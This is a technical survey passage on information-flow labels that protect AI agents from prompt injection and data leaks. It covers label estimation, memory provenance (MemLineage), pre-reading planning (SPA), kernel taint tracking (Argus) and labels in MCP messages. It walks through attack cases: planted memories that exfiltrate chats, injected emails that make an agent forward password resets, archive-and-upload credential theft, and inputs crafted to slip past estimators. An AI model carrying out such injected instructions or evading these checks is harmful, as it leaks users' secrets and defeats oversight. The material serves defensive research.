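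Dongol proves that an agent with a fixed plan passes if, by the time it first reads untrusted text, the software has permanently withdrawn every tool that an injection could call. The proof assumes that each injected command triggers a single call and that the attacker sees the agent's messages but not their timing. This rule would stop Alex's agent from replying to any email it had read. Relative security doesn't measure that loss, because the imaginary agent loses the same tools, and software that refused every call would also pass. The comparison also requires a plan made before the agent reads anything untrusted, so it doesn't cover agents such as Codex, whose model chooses each action as it goes.

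## Estimating which inputs an output depends on

A context label is based on the assumption that everything an agent has read may have shaped what it writes. This is safe, but the label is often stricter than the output requires. *Permissive Information-Flow Analysis for Large Language Models* (Siddiqui, Gaonkar and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a user who asks how many people live in New York City. The agent's search returns a trusted result giving 8.4 million and an untrusted one giving around 8 million. The agent answers "8.4 million", which it could have written from the trusted result alone, but the join still marks the answer as untrusted. Security researchers call the build-up of such unnecessary restrictions label creep.

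*Sightline* (Xu, Li et al., 2026) measured how often part of a model's input goes unused. The study used prompt templates from open-source programs, which the software fills in with values such as a user's question or a retrieved document. Depending on the model, 12% to 14% of these values had no visible effect on the output. The join was therefore right about most individual values. But one irrelevant value can raise the label of the whole output, and an agent has collected many such values by its thirtieth step.

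### How a source can matter

A narrower label would cover only the sources the output depends on. *Ghost in the Agent* (Cai, Tang and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes three ways untrusted content reaches a sensitive action.

An input's content may reach the output, often in new words. In one case, a hidden instruction on a web page directs a research agent to include a confidential patient note in its memo, rewritten in "polished analyst language". The memo gives the patient's diagnosis and treatment without copying a sentence from the note.

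A source may also change a decision without leaving any of its words in the result. Suppose a stranger's email leads Alex's agent to delete a message from Marco. The delete command contains only the number of Marco's message, so comparing the command's text with the email's would not connect the two.

Finally, either kind of influence may be delayed. For example, an agent might save a confidential revenue forecast as a note in its memory, and a new session might use that note in a report days later. The second session's log doesn't contain the original document, so the software can trace the report to that document only if it recorded where the note came from.

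### Rerunning the model with fewer sources

Siddiqui and colleagues' method, permissive propagation, looks for a less restrictive label that would still support the answer:

1. The model answers from all the documents, C.
2. For each less restrictive label L′, the software takes only the documents that L′ allows, C′, and measures how likely the model would have been to give the same answer from those.
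3. It picks the least restrictive label for which the answer remains nearly as likely.
4. The model answers again from those documents alone. The software discards the first answer and returns the second with the label L′.

The measure is perplexity, which is 1 divided by the (geometric) average probability that the model gave each token of the answer. A label passes if

perplexity(answer | C′) − perplexity(answer | C) ≤ λ

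where λ is a tolerance that the developer sets. Suppose the average probability is 0.8 with both search results and 0.7 with only the trusted one. The perplexities are 1.25 and 1.43, and the difference of 0.18 is within the tolerance of 0.2 that Siddiqui and colleagues used for agents. The answer can therefore be trusted. If only the untrusted result gave the population, the average might fall to 0.2 and the perplexity rise to 5, so the label would stay.

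The fourth step makes the method safe. A prompt injection may distort the estimate, but the model doesn't see it when writing the final answer, so a wrong estimate makes the answer worse without leaking the hidden text. A small leak remains because the choice of label still depends on all the documents. If Priya's figures determine whether an answer is labeled public or secret, an outsider who sees the label may learn up to one bit about them.

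Siddiqui and colleagues tested the method on Llama 2 models, which are now very old. In 20 invented agent conversations where a less restrictive label was possible, the method found it in 17 with the smaller model and 19 with the larger. It did less well on pairs of real and fake news articles, where the smaller model found the less restrictive label in about 57% of the cases that had one. In about 23% of the cases where it loosened a label, it left out a source that the answer needed.

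Asking the model which documents it had used was less reliable than the search. In a puzzle with 14 documents, each with its own label, the search found exactly the right combinations 86% of the time, while the larger model's own account was right 13% of the time and the smaller model's 2%. Since the larger model did better than the smaller one, current models may be much better at this.

With two labels, such as trusted and untrusted, the search needs only a few extra runs. The search is harder with reader sets, because 14 emails with different readers have up to 2¹⁴ = 16,384 combinations. Software can skip the search if the text's destination is known in advance. For example, when Alex asks for a reply to Marco, the software can leave out Priya's email from the start.

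### Screening each step of an agent's work

*RTBAS* (Zhong, Chen and colleagues, 2025) applies a similar idea every time an agent acts. A screener marks the parts of the history that are relevant to the next step. The software joins the labels of those parts and masks everything more restricted than the joined label. The model then chooses its next tool call based on what is left, and the software runs the usual policy check on that call. If the call fails, the software asks the user.

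One screener is a second language model that lists the relevant parts. The other relies on attention, the weights that determine how much a model draws on each earlier token as it computes the next. A small neural network uses these weights to classify each part as relevant or not, and was right 81% of the time on test examples.

Zhong and colleagues argue that the screener's mistakes can't compromise security. If it marks too much, the user gets unnecessary requests for approval, and if it marks too little, the model lacks information it needs. Permissive propagation gives the same protection and has the same small leak through the choice of label.

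On AgentDojo with GPT-4o, both versions stopped every attack that violated the policy. With no attack, task completion fell by 10% when the second model did the screening and by 7.4% when attention was used. The Slack tasks were affected most, with only 22% and 33% completed respectively, because many of them require the agent to act on content from an untrusted website. The untrusted label is correct in those tasks, so better screening would not remove it.

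Screening also roughly doubled the cost and time of the banking tasks, but it reduced interruptions. In 37 test cases about shopping, payments and flights, the version with a second model asked for unnecessary confirmation in 8% of cases, compared with 30% for a system that always asks.

### A removal test on Alex's inbox

Running a model without one source can also show which email caused a particular action. Suppose Alex asks an agent to deal with the inbox, and the log shows that it forwarded password-reset messages to an outside address. To test whether the stranger's email was responsible, the software can do the following:

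1. Return to the point just before the agent acted on the inbox.
2. Replace the stranger's text with something neutral, such as "Thanks, I received your message", and leave the rest unchanged.
3. Run the agent again with simulated tools, so that nobody receives a second email.
4. Compare the tool calls.

| Tool call | With the stranger's email | With neutral text | Likely conclusion |
|---|---|---|---|
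| Thank Priya for the sales preview | Yes | Yes | Did not depend on the email |
| Tell Marco that Alex will reply later | Yes | Yes | Did not depend on the email |
| Forward the password-reset messages | Yes | No | Depended on the email |

The replacement has to be neutral because a new request could cause actions of its own. One rerun is also weak evidence, since a model may act differently each time on the same input. The quantity to estimate is

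effect = P(call | original email) − P(call | neutral text)

If an email changes the agent's behaviour in one run in 20, ten reruns will show no effect about 60% of the time, since 0.95¹⁰ ≈ 0.60.

The test can miss a source's influence when its content is repeated. If the stranger sends the same command in two emails, the agent still forwards the messages when either email is replaced, so each appears harmless. Xu and colleagues prove that removing one copy at a time cannot detect this kind of influence. They also measured how often a removal test ranked a source that mattered above one that didn't. With two extra copies of the source in the prompt, the score fell from 93–97% to 54–69%, where guessing would score 50%.

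Replacing all the untrusted emails at once solves this problem, and permissive propagation replaces them together automatically because it groups documents by label. But the result shows only that at least one untrusted email mattered, so Alex still has to find out which.

### NeuroTaint

Cai and colleagues' system, NeuroTaint, combines text comparison with a removal test to audit an agent's log after the task. For each sensitive action, it collects the untrusted sources that could have led to it, including saved ones from earlier sessions. It then tries these checks in order:

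1. It looks for a random code that the software added to the source when the agent read it.
2. It looks for shared wording between the source and the action.
3. It compares their meanings. A small model represents each text as a list of numbers, with similar lists for similar meanings.
4. It compares the action with separate pieces of the source, because one malicious paragraph hardly changes the meaning of a long page.
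5. If nothing matches, it carries out a removal test.

This removal test is weaker than the one on Alex's inbox because the agent doesn't run again. Instead, NeuroTaint shows another model the history with and without the source and asks it to predict whether the agent would still make the call. That model also produces the confidence score for its prediction.

Cai and colleagues tested NeuroTaint on TaintBench, a set of 400 scenarios that they built across 20 agent frameworks (software kits for building agents). In half of the scenarios, untrusted content influences a sensitive action. They compared NeuroTaint with a baseline modelled on FIDES, using F1, a score that combines precision P (the share of alarms that are correct) and recall R (the share of real flows found):

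F1 = 2PR/(P + R)

The last row of the table is a calculation for comparison, not a system they tested.

| Method | Real flows found, of 200 | False alarms, of 200 | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| NeuroTaint | 187 | 16 | 0.928 |
| FIDES-style baseline | 108 | 106 | 0.522 |
| Raising an alarm every time | 200 | 200 | 0.667 |

The comparison is unfair to FIDES, which is meant to block flows that *might* happen, because TaintBench counts a block as a mistake whenever the flow did not happen. Even so, a cautious rule should miss very little, and the baseline did worse than a rule that flags every case. It missed 23 of the 40 cases in which a source only changed a decision, although a context label covers such cases by design. In four of the frameworks it flagged nothing, which accounts for 40 of its 92 misses. These failures probably reflect how the baseline was set up more than any weakness of the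 join.

There are also reasons for some caution about NeuroTaint's own score. Its developers wrote the scenarios and decided the correct answers, although they fixed both before comparing the systems. NeuroTaint raised a false alarm in all 14 scenarios where the source and the action merely shared a topic. Emails in an office thread nearly always share a topic, so an audit of Alex's inbox could flag many harmless replies. Cai and colleagues mention a similarity threshold of 0.95 for "safe-control policies", stricter than the usual 0.60. If these policies belong to the scenarios without a flow, as the name suggests, the stricter threshold helped keep false alarms low.

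On two older benchmarks, which measure unsafe actions instead of flows, NeuroTaint and the baseline scored almost the same. The main test used GPT-4.1 mini to run the agents. With Claude Opus 4.6, NeuroTaint's recall on TaintBench fell from 0.935 to 0.547, at least partly because the stronger model refused some of the attacks, which left fewer flows to find.

The audit can help Alex's company find out which email caused the damage and what else that email influenced, but it runs too late to stop the password-reset messages from leaving.

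### Reading the model's internals

Sightline, a system by Xu and colleagues, uses attention to estimate how much inputs influence an output, without rerunning the agent. In a transformer, the design behind most language models, only attention moves information from one position in the text to another. Xu and colleagues prove that if no later position attends to a passage, small changes to that passage cannot affect the output.

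In practice, models attend at least slightly to everything, but weak attention doesn't prove that a passage is irrelevant. Xu and colleagues construct an example in which a passage gets about two billionths of the attention, yet changing it reverses the answer. Strong attention doesn't prove that a passage matters either, because a model may read it without using it.

Sightline therefore learns from labelled examples which patterns of attention indicate real use, and gives each source a score. To limit how often it wrongly clears a source, the developers take n examples of sources that did matter and set the threshold at the k-th lowest score, where

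k = ⌊α(n + 1)⌋

and α is the acceptable share of misses. With 999 examples and α = 1%, k is 10. If a new source that matters resembles the examples, its score is equally likely to fall at any of the 1,000 possible ranks, so the chance that it falls below the threshold is at most 10 in 1,000.

On four small open models, Sightline missed about 1% of the sources that affected the output and correctly ruled out 44% to 66% of those that did not. It took at most 0.2 seconds per call. A company that uses a closed model can have an open model read the same prompt and output, which worked about as well.

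Xu and colleagues also tested Sightline on AgentDojo, with an agent under attack and α set to 5%. Sightline removed half of the unnecessary labels, and none of the 34 tool calls that carried out an attack got past a policy against untrusted influence. But with only 34 calls, the true failure rate could be as high as 8%.

The 1% limit is an average, and the chance of at least one miss grows with the number of calls. If an agent makes 50 calls, each with an independent 1% chance of a miss, that chance is 1 − 0.99⁵⁰, or about 39%. The limit also depends on new cases resembling the examples, and an attacker can write an email unlike them.

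*Agent Security is a Systems Problem* suggests that if researchers could use a model's internals to describe what it does as an ordinary algorithm, software could track labels through that algorithm step by step. The paper presents this as a research problem, along with causal tests and graded labels.

### Graded labels

A graded label would record how much information an output contains about each source. Alex's summary might contain 40 bits about Priya's email and a tenth of a bit about Marco's, and a policy could ignore amounts below some limit. *GIF* (Geometric Information Flow, 2026) proposes estimating how much an observer of the output could learn about a passage in the input, and whether that is enough to require a policy decision. It argues that requiring zero influence is too strict for language models because any token may weakly affect any later one.

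The amount of information can be misleading, since whether sales went up is only one bit. GIF's measure also depends on how the output responds to small changes in the input, and Xu and colleagues show that this response shrinks towards zero as the model becomes certain of its answer. If Priya's email makes the model almost certain to write "yes", slightly changing the email has almost no effect, so the measure is near zero even though the email decided the answer. On the outputs that models were most certain of, Xu and colleagues' version of the measure ranked sources correctly 49% to 65% of the time. Adapting it to look at 32 tokens instead of one raised this to 63% to 75%.

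A policy would also need to keep a running total, since small permitted amounts add up over many questions.

### Estimates and guarantees

*Agent Security is a Systems Problem* objects to using a language model as a security monitor because nobody can state exactly what the model will allow, and attackers can write inputs that exploit its mistakes. The same objection applies to estimated labels. If an estimator wrongly decides that the stranger's email didn't matter, the policy engine will treat the agent's next action as trusted. An attacker would therefore try to write emails that change the agent's actions while seeming irrelevant to the estimator.

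But the paper acknowledges that labelling every output with every source "defeats the purpose of tracking". Zhong and colleagues warn that people may stop using the system if it constantly asks them for confirmation. If Alex turns the checks off because they interrupt every task, they no longer guarantee anything.

The harm a wrong estimate can do depends on how the software uses it. In permissive propagation and RTBAS, the estimate only decides which sources the model can read before it writes the final version, so that version can't contain anything from the hidden sources even if the estimate is wrong. Sightline removes labels from text that the model wrote with access to every source, so a mistake can leak a secret or let an injected command through.

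Rerunning is therefore the better default for anything that leaves the company or spends money, even at twice the cost. Relabelling existing text is easier to justify for a draft that only Alex will read, because a mistake there does little harm. The risk grows if the agent saves the draft, because later sessions may rely on a wrong label after the stranger's email has left the context.

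## Labels on stored content: files, memory and later sessions

Even a correct label can disappear when an agent saves its work. Suppose a stranger pretending to be Alex's caterer emails Alex about a new bank account. Alex's agent reads the email, and the software raises the context label to untrusted. The agent then saves a note: "The caterer's account number is now 4471." The note is stored in a text file, but the label exists only in the running program, so it is lost when Alex closes the session and the program ends.

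On Thursday, Alex asks the agent to pay the caterer. The new session starts with a trusted context, and the agent opens its notes. One sentence in them came from a stranger, but nothing in the agent's file marks it that way, so the payment passes the trusted-action rule. The same can happen when an agent writes a spreadsheet or fills in a database record.

A chat assistant's memory is a list of facts and preferences about the user. It is riskier than a file because the assistant may load it into every new conversation, whereas an agent has to open a file.

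### Planted memories

Embrace The Red's *Spyware Injection Into Your ChatGPT's Long-Term Memory (SpAIware)* describes an attack that a security researcher demonstrated on ChatGPT's Mac app in 2024. The user asked ChatGPT about a web page or document that contained an instruction to save a memory. The saved memory was an instruction to send the user's messages and ChatGPT's replies to the attacker's server by loading an invisible image. ChatGPT then did so in every new conversation.

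The researcher reported in May 2024 that web pages could plant false memories, and OpenAI closed the report as a model safety issue, not a security one. After a demonstration of the data theft in June, OpenAI fixed the app in September so that data could no longer leave through images, but web pages could still plant memories.

*Agent Security is a Systems Problem* treats the attack as tampering with a trusted part of the system, because ChatGPT presumably relies on its memories as a record of what the user wants. A stored label would have marked the planted memory as untrusted. But if the assistant loads every memory at the start of each conversation, one untrusted memory taints every later conversation. The software would have to keep untrusted memories out of the context until a task needs them, or ask the user before saving them.

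The same researcher later found that a document could add or delete memories in Microsoft 365 Copilot, a flaw that Microsoft reported fixed in December 2025. According to Embrace The Red's *Copirate 365 at DEF CON*, memory was on by default, and Microsoft's documentation still stated in April 2026 that memory changes weren't recorded in the audit log. A company therefore couldn't use that log to tell when a false memory had appeared. Embrace The Red recommends that assistants save a memory automatically only when the user's own message clearly asks for it, and otherwise suggest it to the user first.

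Companies have since used planted memories for marketing. Microsoft (2026) reviewed links to AI assistants in email traffic over 60 days and found 50 different prompts, from 31 companies, designed to change an assistant's memory. Typically, a website has a "Summarize with AI" button that opens the visitor's assistant with a prefilled prompt, which combines a request to summarize the page with an instruction to remember the company as a trusted source. If the assistant follows the instruction, it treats this as the user's own preference, perhaps weeks later when the user asks which product to buy. All the companies were real businesses, including a security vendor, and free tools can generate the buttons.

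Microsoft counted attempts, not successes, and reports that the technique's effect varied between assistants and over time. Labels based on where text came from are hard to apply here, because the planted sentence arrives as part of the user's own message. The software would have to record that Alex only clicked a link, and that the link filled in the prompt.

### What MemLineage stores with each memory

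One remedy is to save the label and the ancestry with the text. *Memlineage* (Ouyang and Hou, May 2026) describes a system that does this for an agent's memory.

| Stored with each memory | Purpose |
|---|---|
| The text and its writer (the user, an agent, a tool or an outsider) | Shows who saved it |
| A trust level from 0 to 3 | Tells the software which actions the memory may support |
| A list of parents, the stored items in the context when the agent wrote it | Records the ancestry |
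| A weight from 0 to 1 for each parent | Estimates how much that parent influenced the text |
| Fingerprints of the original data and of the context | Allow a later check against the originals |
| A digital signature over all the other fields | Reveals any change |

Level 0 means trusted, 1 derived from trusted material, 2 derived from untrusted material, and 3 external. When the agent writes a new memory c, the software works out its level from its parents p:

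trust(c) = max trust(p), over every parent whose weight w(p, c) is above a threshold τ

Higher levels are less safe, so the memory takes the highest level among the parents whose weights pass the threshold. Suppose the agent writes Monday's note after reading the stranger's email (level 3, weight 0.9) and a message from Alex (level 0, weight 0.4). With τ = 0.3, both weights pass and the note gets level 3. On Thursday the software reads that level along with the note and blocks the payment, even though the agent wrote the note itself.

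The simplest way to set the weights is to give everything in the context a weight of 1, which amounts to the join. The software can instead estimate them with a second language model or from attention, but estimates can lose a label over several rounds of rewriting. Suppose an agent summarises the stranger's email, later summarises that summary, and so on. If the estimated weight starts at 0.9 and falls by 30% each time, the first five weights are

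0.90, 0.63, 0.44, 0.31, 0.22

With τ = 0.3, the label survives four rounds. At the fifth, no parent passes the threshold, so MemLineage treats the memory as trusted by default. Ouyang and Hou conclude that systems that allow long chains of summaries need a lower threshold than a test of a single summary would suggest.

An attacker can also exploit this default by getting the agent to save a memory without listing its parents, or by lowering the planted text's weight by surrounding it with trusted material. A strict setting blocks consequential actions based on memories with no recorded parents. It also blocks a reminder that Alex dictated directly, unless Alex confirms it or it has a trusted parent.

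### Why the record needs a signature

Anyone who can edit the database could change a 3 in the stored label to a 0. To detect such changes, the software checks the signature each time the agent retrieves the memory and discards the memory if any field has changed.

Signing each memory doesn't reveal whether somebody has removed a memory. MemLineage therefore also keeps a log as a Merkle tree, in which each fingerprint is computed from those below it. Removing or changing an entry changes the top fingerprint, which the software saves at intervals for comparison.

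The agent did write the note on Monday, so a valid signature would not reveal that the claim in it came from a stranger. Ouyang and Hou tested how much signatures help without a record of the content's ancestry.

| Defence | Entry from an unknown writer | Poisoned entry saved in the agent's name | Agent's own summary of planted text |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Attack works | Attack works | Attack works |
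| Signatures only | Stopped | Attack works | Attack works |
| MemLineage | Stopped | Stopped | Stopped |

A fixed script played both the attacker and the agent in these tests, so they show that the rules work as intended but not how often real attacks would fail. Tests with live models were small. Without a defence, an agent running GPT-5.3-Codex sent an email because of a poisoned summary in 5 of 20 trials, and with MemLineage it never did. GPT-5.2 did not send the email under any defence.

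Withholding all stored memories from the agent also stopped the three scripted attacks, but the agent then failed all four harmless tasks. With MemLineage, the agent completed all four. It also completed them under a simpler rule that labels the whole context, because none of the tasks required a consequential action while untrusted text was in the context.

In 13 other cases that did, the simpler rule allowed no actions. Checking each argument separately let the agent complete nine and blocked every value the attacker had supplied. If an injected to-do item gives a false account number, for example, the software can replace it with the number on a trusted bill. This requires a trusted bill, which the researchers provided.

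Checking a stored memory took about 0.08 milliseconds and writing one took about 0.2, both far less time than a call to a language model takes. A stored list of parents is available before the agent acts, unlike the results of NeuroTaint's audit.

### Planning before reading

MemLineage still shows the agent its old memories, with their trust levels attached. *SPA*, published in August 2026, hides the stored text from the planner. In its example, a user asks an agent on Monday to fetch an invoice from Acme and keep the details. On Tuesday the user tells the agent to pay the invoice from the day before. An attacker could have put an instruction in the invoice that might change Tuesday's plan, or a false account number that could misdirect the payment even if the plan is right.

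SPA's planner writes a complete plan for each request before any tool runs. At the end of Monday's request, the software saves each resulting value with its label and a description of what the value is and which request produced it. The planner wrote that description without having read the invoice. On Tuesday the planner reads only the description, which is enough to plan a step that retrieves the payment details. When the software reaches that step, it fetches the value and restores Monday's label with it.

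Before running the plan, the software works out the label of every step. If a step uses the values x₁ to xₙ, its label is

ℓ(step) = ℓ(condition) ⊔ ℓ(x₁) ⊔ … ⊔ ℓ(xₙ)

where the condition is whatever decides whether the step runs. Suppose Alex says, "If the caterer's invoice is under $1,000, book the terrace." The booking contains nothing from the invoice, but the invoice decides whether it happens. The booking therefore gets an untrusted label, and SPA rejects the plan if the booking tool requires trusted input.

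SPA checks both branches of a condition in advance, and any variable a plan defines inside a branch disappears when the branch ends. Later steps therefore can't use a variable that a branch has changed, which prevents the trick with `quiet` and `signal` that leaked a secret through CaMeL.

If one step breaks a rule, SPA rejects the whole plan and does not let the planner try again, because the planner might eventually find a version that passes. If the payment tool accepts only trusted account numbers, SPA will refuse to pay an account number taken from Acme's invoice, even if the invoice is genuine.

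To test memory across requests, the researchers split AgentDojo's 97 tasks into sequences of two to five requests and ran them with GPT-5.4-nano, a small model.

| Version of SPA | Tasks completed without an attack | Attacks that succeeded |
|---|---|---|
| Planner reads the stored values, no label checks | 65.9% | 0.6% |
| Planner reads only descriptions, no label checks | 62.5% | 0.3% |
| Planner reads only descriptions, with label checks | 35.3% | 0.2% |

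Hiding the stored values caused little disruption. When an earlier request had saved the necessary result, the planner retrieved it 95.4% of the time without label checks and 89.9% with them. The label checks were much more disruptive, stopping about 45% of runs, mostly because a tool that required trusted input would have received outside data.

The attack figures provide little evidence of how well the protection works, because hardly any attacks succeeded even without labels. *SPA* acknowledges that the benchmark's attack seldom planted anything that a later request would use. In two of the runs counted as successful attacks on the full system, the system had rejected the plan.

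### Marks on processes and files

MemLineage and SPA can label only what passes through their own software. A coding agent can run a shell command that copies a file or packs it into an archive, and ordinary shell programs do not preserve the agent's labels. The operating system's kernel, however, handles every program's request to open a file or connect to a network.

Kashyap, Ammanaghatta Shivakumar and colleagues (2026), in *Kernel-Layer Runtime Defense for LLM Agents Against Indirect Prompt Injection*, published in November, track secrets at this level. Their system, Argus, runs on Linux and attaches to an existing agent without changes to its code. It starts from a list of sensitive files, such as passwords and access keys, and marks processes (running programs) and files by four rules:

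1. A process that opens a sensitive file gets a mark.
2. A file that a marked process opens for writing gets a mark.
3. A process that reads a marked file, or receives data from a marked process, gets a mark.
4. A process that a marked process starts gets a mark.

An injected instruction could make the agent put an access key in a compressed archive and upload it to a site on the company's allowlist. Each step looks harmless by itself, and a filter that searched the archive for the key would probably miss it.

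| What the agent's commands do | What Argus does |
|---|---|
| `tar` opens the key | Marks the `tar` process |
| `tar` opens `backup.tar` for writing | Marks the archive |
| `curl` opens `backup.tar` | Marks the `curl` process |
| `curl` tries to connect to the permitted site | Holds the connection and checks it |

A marked process can send data freely only to destinations named in the user's request. For any other destination, a language model judges whether the connection fits the request. If the answer is no, Argus stops the `curl` process before it sends any data and lets the agent continue with the rest of its task.

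The marks spread quickly because the kernel tracks which processes exchange data, not what the data means. If the agent prints the key on screen, the output also goes to the agent's own process, which gets a mark, as does every command the agent starts from then until the session ends. The mark works like a context label applied to a whole program. It covers a key that the model copies into a later command, but also a harmless download an hour later. A log file gets a mark even if a marked process opens it for writing and adds only the time.

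Argus remains usable with so many marks because a mark leads to an extra check instead of an automatic refusal. Across four models, the share of tasks completed fell by only 0.7 percentage points on average. The developers used 126 attack scenarios and counted an attack as successful if it worked in any of five runs. With GPT-5.1, the most vulnerable model, the attack success rate fell from 97.3% to 38.9% overall and from 100% to 26.7% in the scenarios about stealing credentials. Attacks that arrived through search results still had an 80% success rate, because the file and network operations they need are common in ordinary work. Claude Opus 4.7 already resisted most attacks, and its rate fell from 8.1% to zero. Argus also compares actions with the user's request, and Kashyap and colleagues did not measure the marks' contribution separately.

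The marks would not help with Monday's note about the caterer, because they track secrets, not untrusted text. They also last only for the session, so an archive the agent saves to disk on Monday has no mark on Tuesday. A later version could save the marks in extended attributes, which are small labels that Linux can store with a file. But many programs drop these attributes when they copy, pack or upload a file.

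### Expiry and deletion

Permanent labels and permanent content can both cause problems. Varonis' *CoSnitch* (2026) describes a flaw in the consumer version of Copilot that let a web page plant a memory with no expiry date. The memory remained after the user changed their password and ended every session, the usual steps after a break-in. TechRadar's *Experts manage to hack Microsoft Copilot by continually asking it questions* reports that Microsoft learned of the flaw in December 2025 and fixed it in August 2026, and that there was no evidence criminals had used it.

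An expiry date limits how long a planted memory can do harm, but only if rewriting the memory does not extend the date. Suppose memories last 30 days and the agent periodically rewrites its notes. A sentence saved on 1 March would expire on 31 March. If the agent copies it into a new note on 30 March and the software allows another 30 days, it lasts until 29 April, and another rewrite before then would extend it again. The new note should therefore keep the original expiry date.

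Some labels can expire too. Priya's sales figures stop being confidential when the company publishes them, so she could set the "confidential" label to expire on that date. An "untrusted" label should not expire, because a stranger's claim doesn't become more reliable with age.

Deletion is harder because the agent may have used the content in many places. Suppose Tomas asks Alex to delete the email about his operation. By then the agent has saved a note about it, written a plan for covering his work and mentioned his absence in a team summary. If the software recorded which sources each text was made from, it can find all three. It can delete the note, which contains nothing else. The plan and the summary also contain other people's work, so the agent should rewrite them from the remaining sources. Deleting the word "operation" would not be enough if another sentence refers to his recovery.

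Only some deletions should spread like this. Alex may delete the caterer's email after the lunch just to clear the inbox, but the record of the payment should stay. The software therefore needs the reason for each deletion. MemLineage adds a marker to its log that identifies the deleted memory and gives the reason.

The software must also keep the ancestry after the text is deleted. If it erased every trace of the stranger's email and then recalculated the trust level of Monday's note, the note would have no known parents and would count as trusted by default. MemLineage's log keeps a fingerprint of each deleted entry, which contains none of the entry's words but shows that it existed. A company could keep that fingerprint and the trust level while erasing what Tomas wrote about his health.

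### Saved labels and fresh lookups

Reader sets also change. Suppose Priya shares a project file with Alex and Tomas, and Alex's agent saves a summary with the readers {Alex, Priya, Tomas}. A month later, Tomas leaves the project and Priya removes him from the file. SPA restores the saved label, so the agent could still send him the summary. If the software looked up the file's current readers instead, Tomas would no longer be an allowed reader.

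A fresh lookup can also give the wrong answer. Suppose Lena's budget lists everyone's salaries, and only she and Alex can open it. The agent summarises it. Lena then deletes the salaries and shares the budget with all staff. A lookup would now let all staff read the summary, which still contains the salaries.

The software can avoid both mistakes by using the saved readers and the current ones together. For a text made from several sources, the permitted readers are

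⋂ᵢ (Sᵢ,saved ∩ Sᵢ,now)

where Sᵢ is the reader set of source i. Tomas drops out because he is no longer on the current list, and the rest of the staff stay out of the salaries because they were never on the saved one. If Lena later adds Marco to a source that has not changed since the agent read it, the software can add him to that source's saved set too, since he could read the same facts there. He may then read the summary if its other sources also permit it.

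This requires the software to save each source's identity, version and readers, because the join alone does not contain enough information. A summary labelled {Alex} might come from one private email or from ten emails with different readers, and only the full list of sources shows whether a change to one of them matters. If a source is no longer available, the software can use the readers it saved for that source, but it should never treat the missing list as permission for everyone.

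The software also needs to look up trust levels afresh. If somebody has broken into Marco's account, the software can use a stored list of each note's parents to find every note based on his messages since the break-in, including summaries of summaries, and mark it untrusted. MemLineage's signature covers the trust level, so the software would have to add a newly signed record instead of editing the old one.

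These changes can't undo what has already happened. If Tomas read the project summary before Priya removed him, he still knows what was in it. And if the agent emailed the cover plan to a temping agency, Alex's software can only send the agency a request to delete its copy.

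## Passing labels between tools, agents and organisations

The temping agency received the cover plan without its label, because Alex's software keeps labels in its own records and an email has no agreed place for them. Programs inside a single company have the same problem. A mail server stores the list of people who received Priya's message, but the list protects her figures only if the server can send it in a form the agent's software can read.

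### Why labels belong beside the text

The software should keep the label in a separate field that neither the sender nor the model can write to, and ignore anything in the text that looks like a label. Adding a line to the text, such as "Trusted. Readers: Alex, Priya", would be the simplest method, but anyone can type such a line, so a stranger could declare an email trusted. A model could also drop the line from a summary, or copy it onto a text it doesn't fit.

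The software can still show the model a copy of the label. Microsoft suggests that an agent given the labels and rules can plan its work to avoid blocked actions. But the software should never take a label from the model's output.

Since 2004, Windows has kept a hidden label called the Mark of the Web beside downloaded files. The browser adds this label when it saves a file, recording the zone the file came from and often its web address. Word opens marked documents in a read-only mode, and since 2022 Office has blocked macros (small programs inside documents) in marked files by default. Nobody can forge the mark by editing a document's text, but it is easy to lose.

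| What happens to the file | What happens to the mark |
|---|---|
| Someone copies it to a USB stick with a simpler file system | The stick has nowhere to store the mark |
| Someone unpacks it from an archive | It depends on the program; 7-Zip added an option to pass on the mark in 2022 but left it off by default |
| Someone opens it from a disk image | Until a fix in November 2022, files inside a marked image could open without a mark |
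| Someone sends it by email | Only the contents travel, though the recipient's software may add a new mark |
| The user clicks "Unblock" | Windows deletes the mark |

Windows treats an unmarked file much like one made on the user's own computer, so a file that loses its mark is trusted more. After Microsoft announced that it would block macros, criminals sent more malicious files inside disk images. Labels for agents will have the same weakness if software treats unlabelled data as safe.

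### Labels in MCP messages

In the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a company that offers a service runs a server, and the agent's software acts as the client. The server sends the client a list of tools, with a description of each tool's arguments. The client then calls a tool by name and receives a result.

MCP messages have a field for extra information, called `_meta`. In a prototype from June 2026, Microsoft puts labels in this field, both in the client's calls and in the server's results. Suppose Alex's agent has read a caterer's website and now tries to send Marco the text of Priya's email, which the software has kept hidden from the planner in a variable. The call might look like this:

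```
{
  "name": "send_email",
  "arguments": {
    "to": "marco@example.com",
    "body": "Sales are up on last quarter."
  },
  "_meta": {
    "com.github.ifc/labels": {
      "$": {
        "integrity": "untrusted",
        "confidentiality": "public"
      },
      "$.arguments.body": {
        "integrity": "trusted",
        "confidentiality": ["alex", "priya"]
      }
    }
  }
}
```

The dollar sign stands for the whole message, and its label is the context label. The context is untrusted because of the website, and public because the planner has read nothing confidential. The body has its own label, but the recipient's address has none, so it inherits "untrusted" from the message. Inheritance also works upwards, so an unlabelled list of emails takes its label from the emails in it. Software therefore only has to label the parts that differ from their surroundings.

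A server can also send a policy with each tool's description. The client runs the policy before the call to determine whether to allow it, refuse it or ask the user. Here the client would ask Alex, because Marco is not among the body's readers. But a client that relied only on such policies would let each server set the rules for what data it may receive, so Alex's company should add its own rules for servers it doesn't control.

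The labels in a call can themselves reveal information. The list of readers above reveals Priya's involvement to whoever runs the mail server. This is harmless if her employer runs it, but an outside operator doesn't need to know. To avoid revealing this, the client can check the call, remove the labels before sending it, and reapply them to the response.

Clients and servers that don't support these labels ignore them, so companies can adopt them gradually, but the labels have no effect in an ordinary client. The client and server must also use the same field name. GitHub's server code in May 2026 used `ifc`, whereas Microsoft's June example uses `com.github.ifc/labels`. The Model Context Protocol project has set standard names in `_meta` for trace data, which engineers use to follow a request through several programs, and it could do the same for labels.

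### GitHub's labels

Microsoft worked with GitHub to add labels to the results of GitHub's MCP server. The server's code documentation on pkg.go.dev, a site for packages in the Go programming language, gives a rule for each kind of result.

| Result | Integrity | Confidentiality | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| File in a public repository | Untrusted | Public | Outsiders can propose changes |
| File in a private repository | Trusted | Private | Only collaborators can change it |
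| Issue in a private repository | Untrusted | Private | An attacker may control the text |
| Log of an automated build | Untrusted | As for the repository | Logs repeat text from proposed changes and downloads |
| A public repository's list of collaborators | Trusted | Private | Seeing the list requires write access |
| Releases, including an unpublished draft | Trusted | Private | Only people with write access can see drafts |

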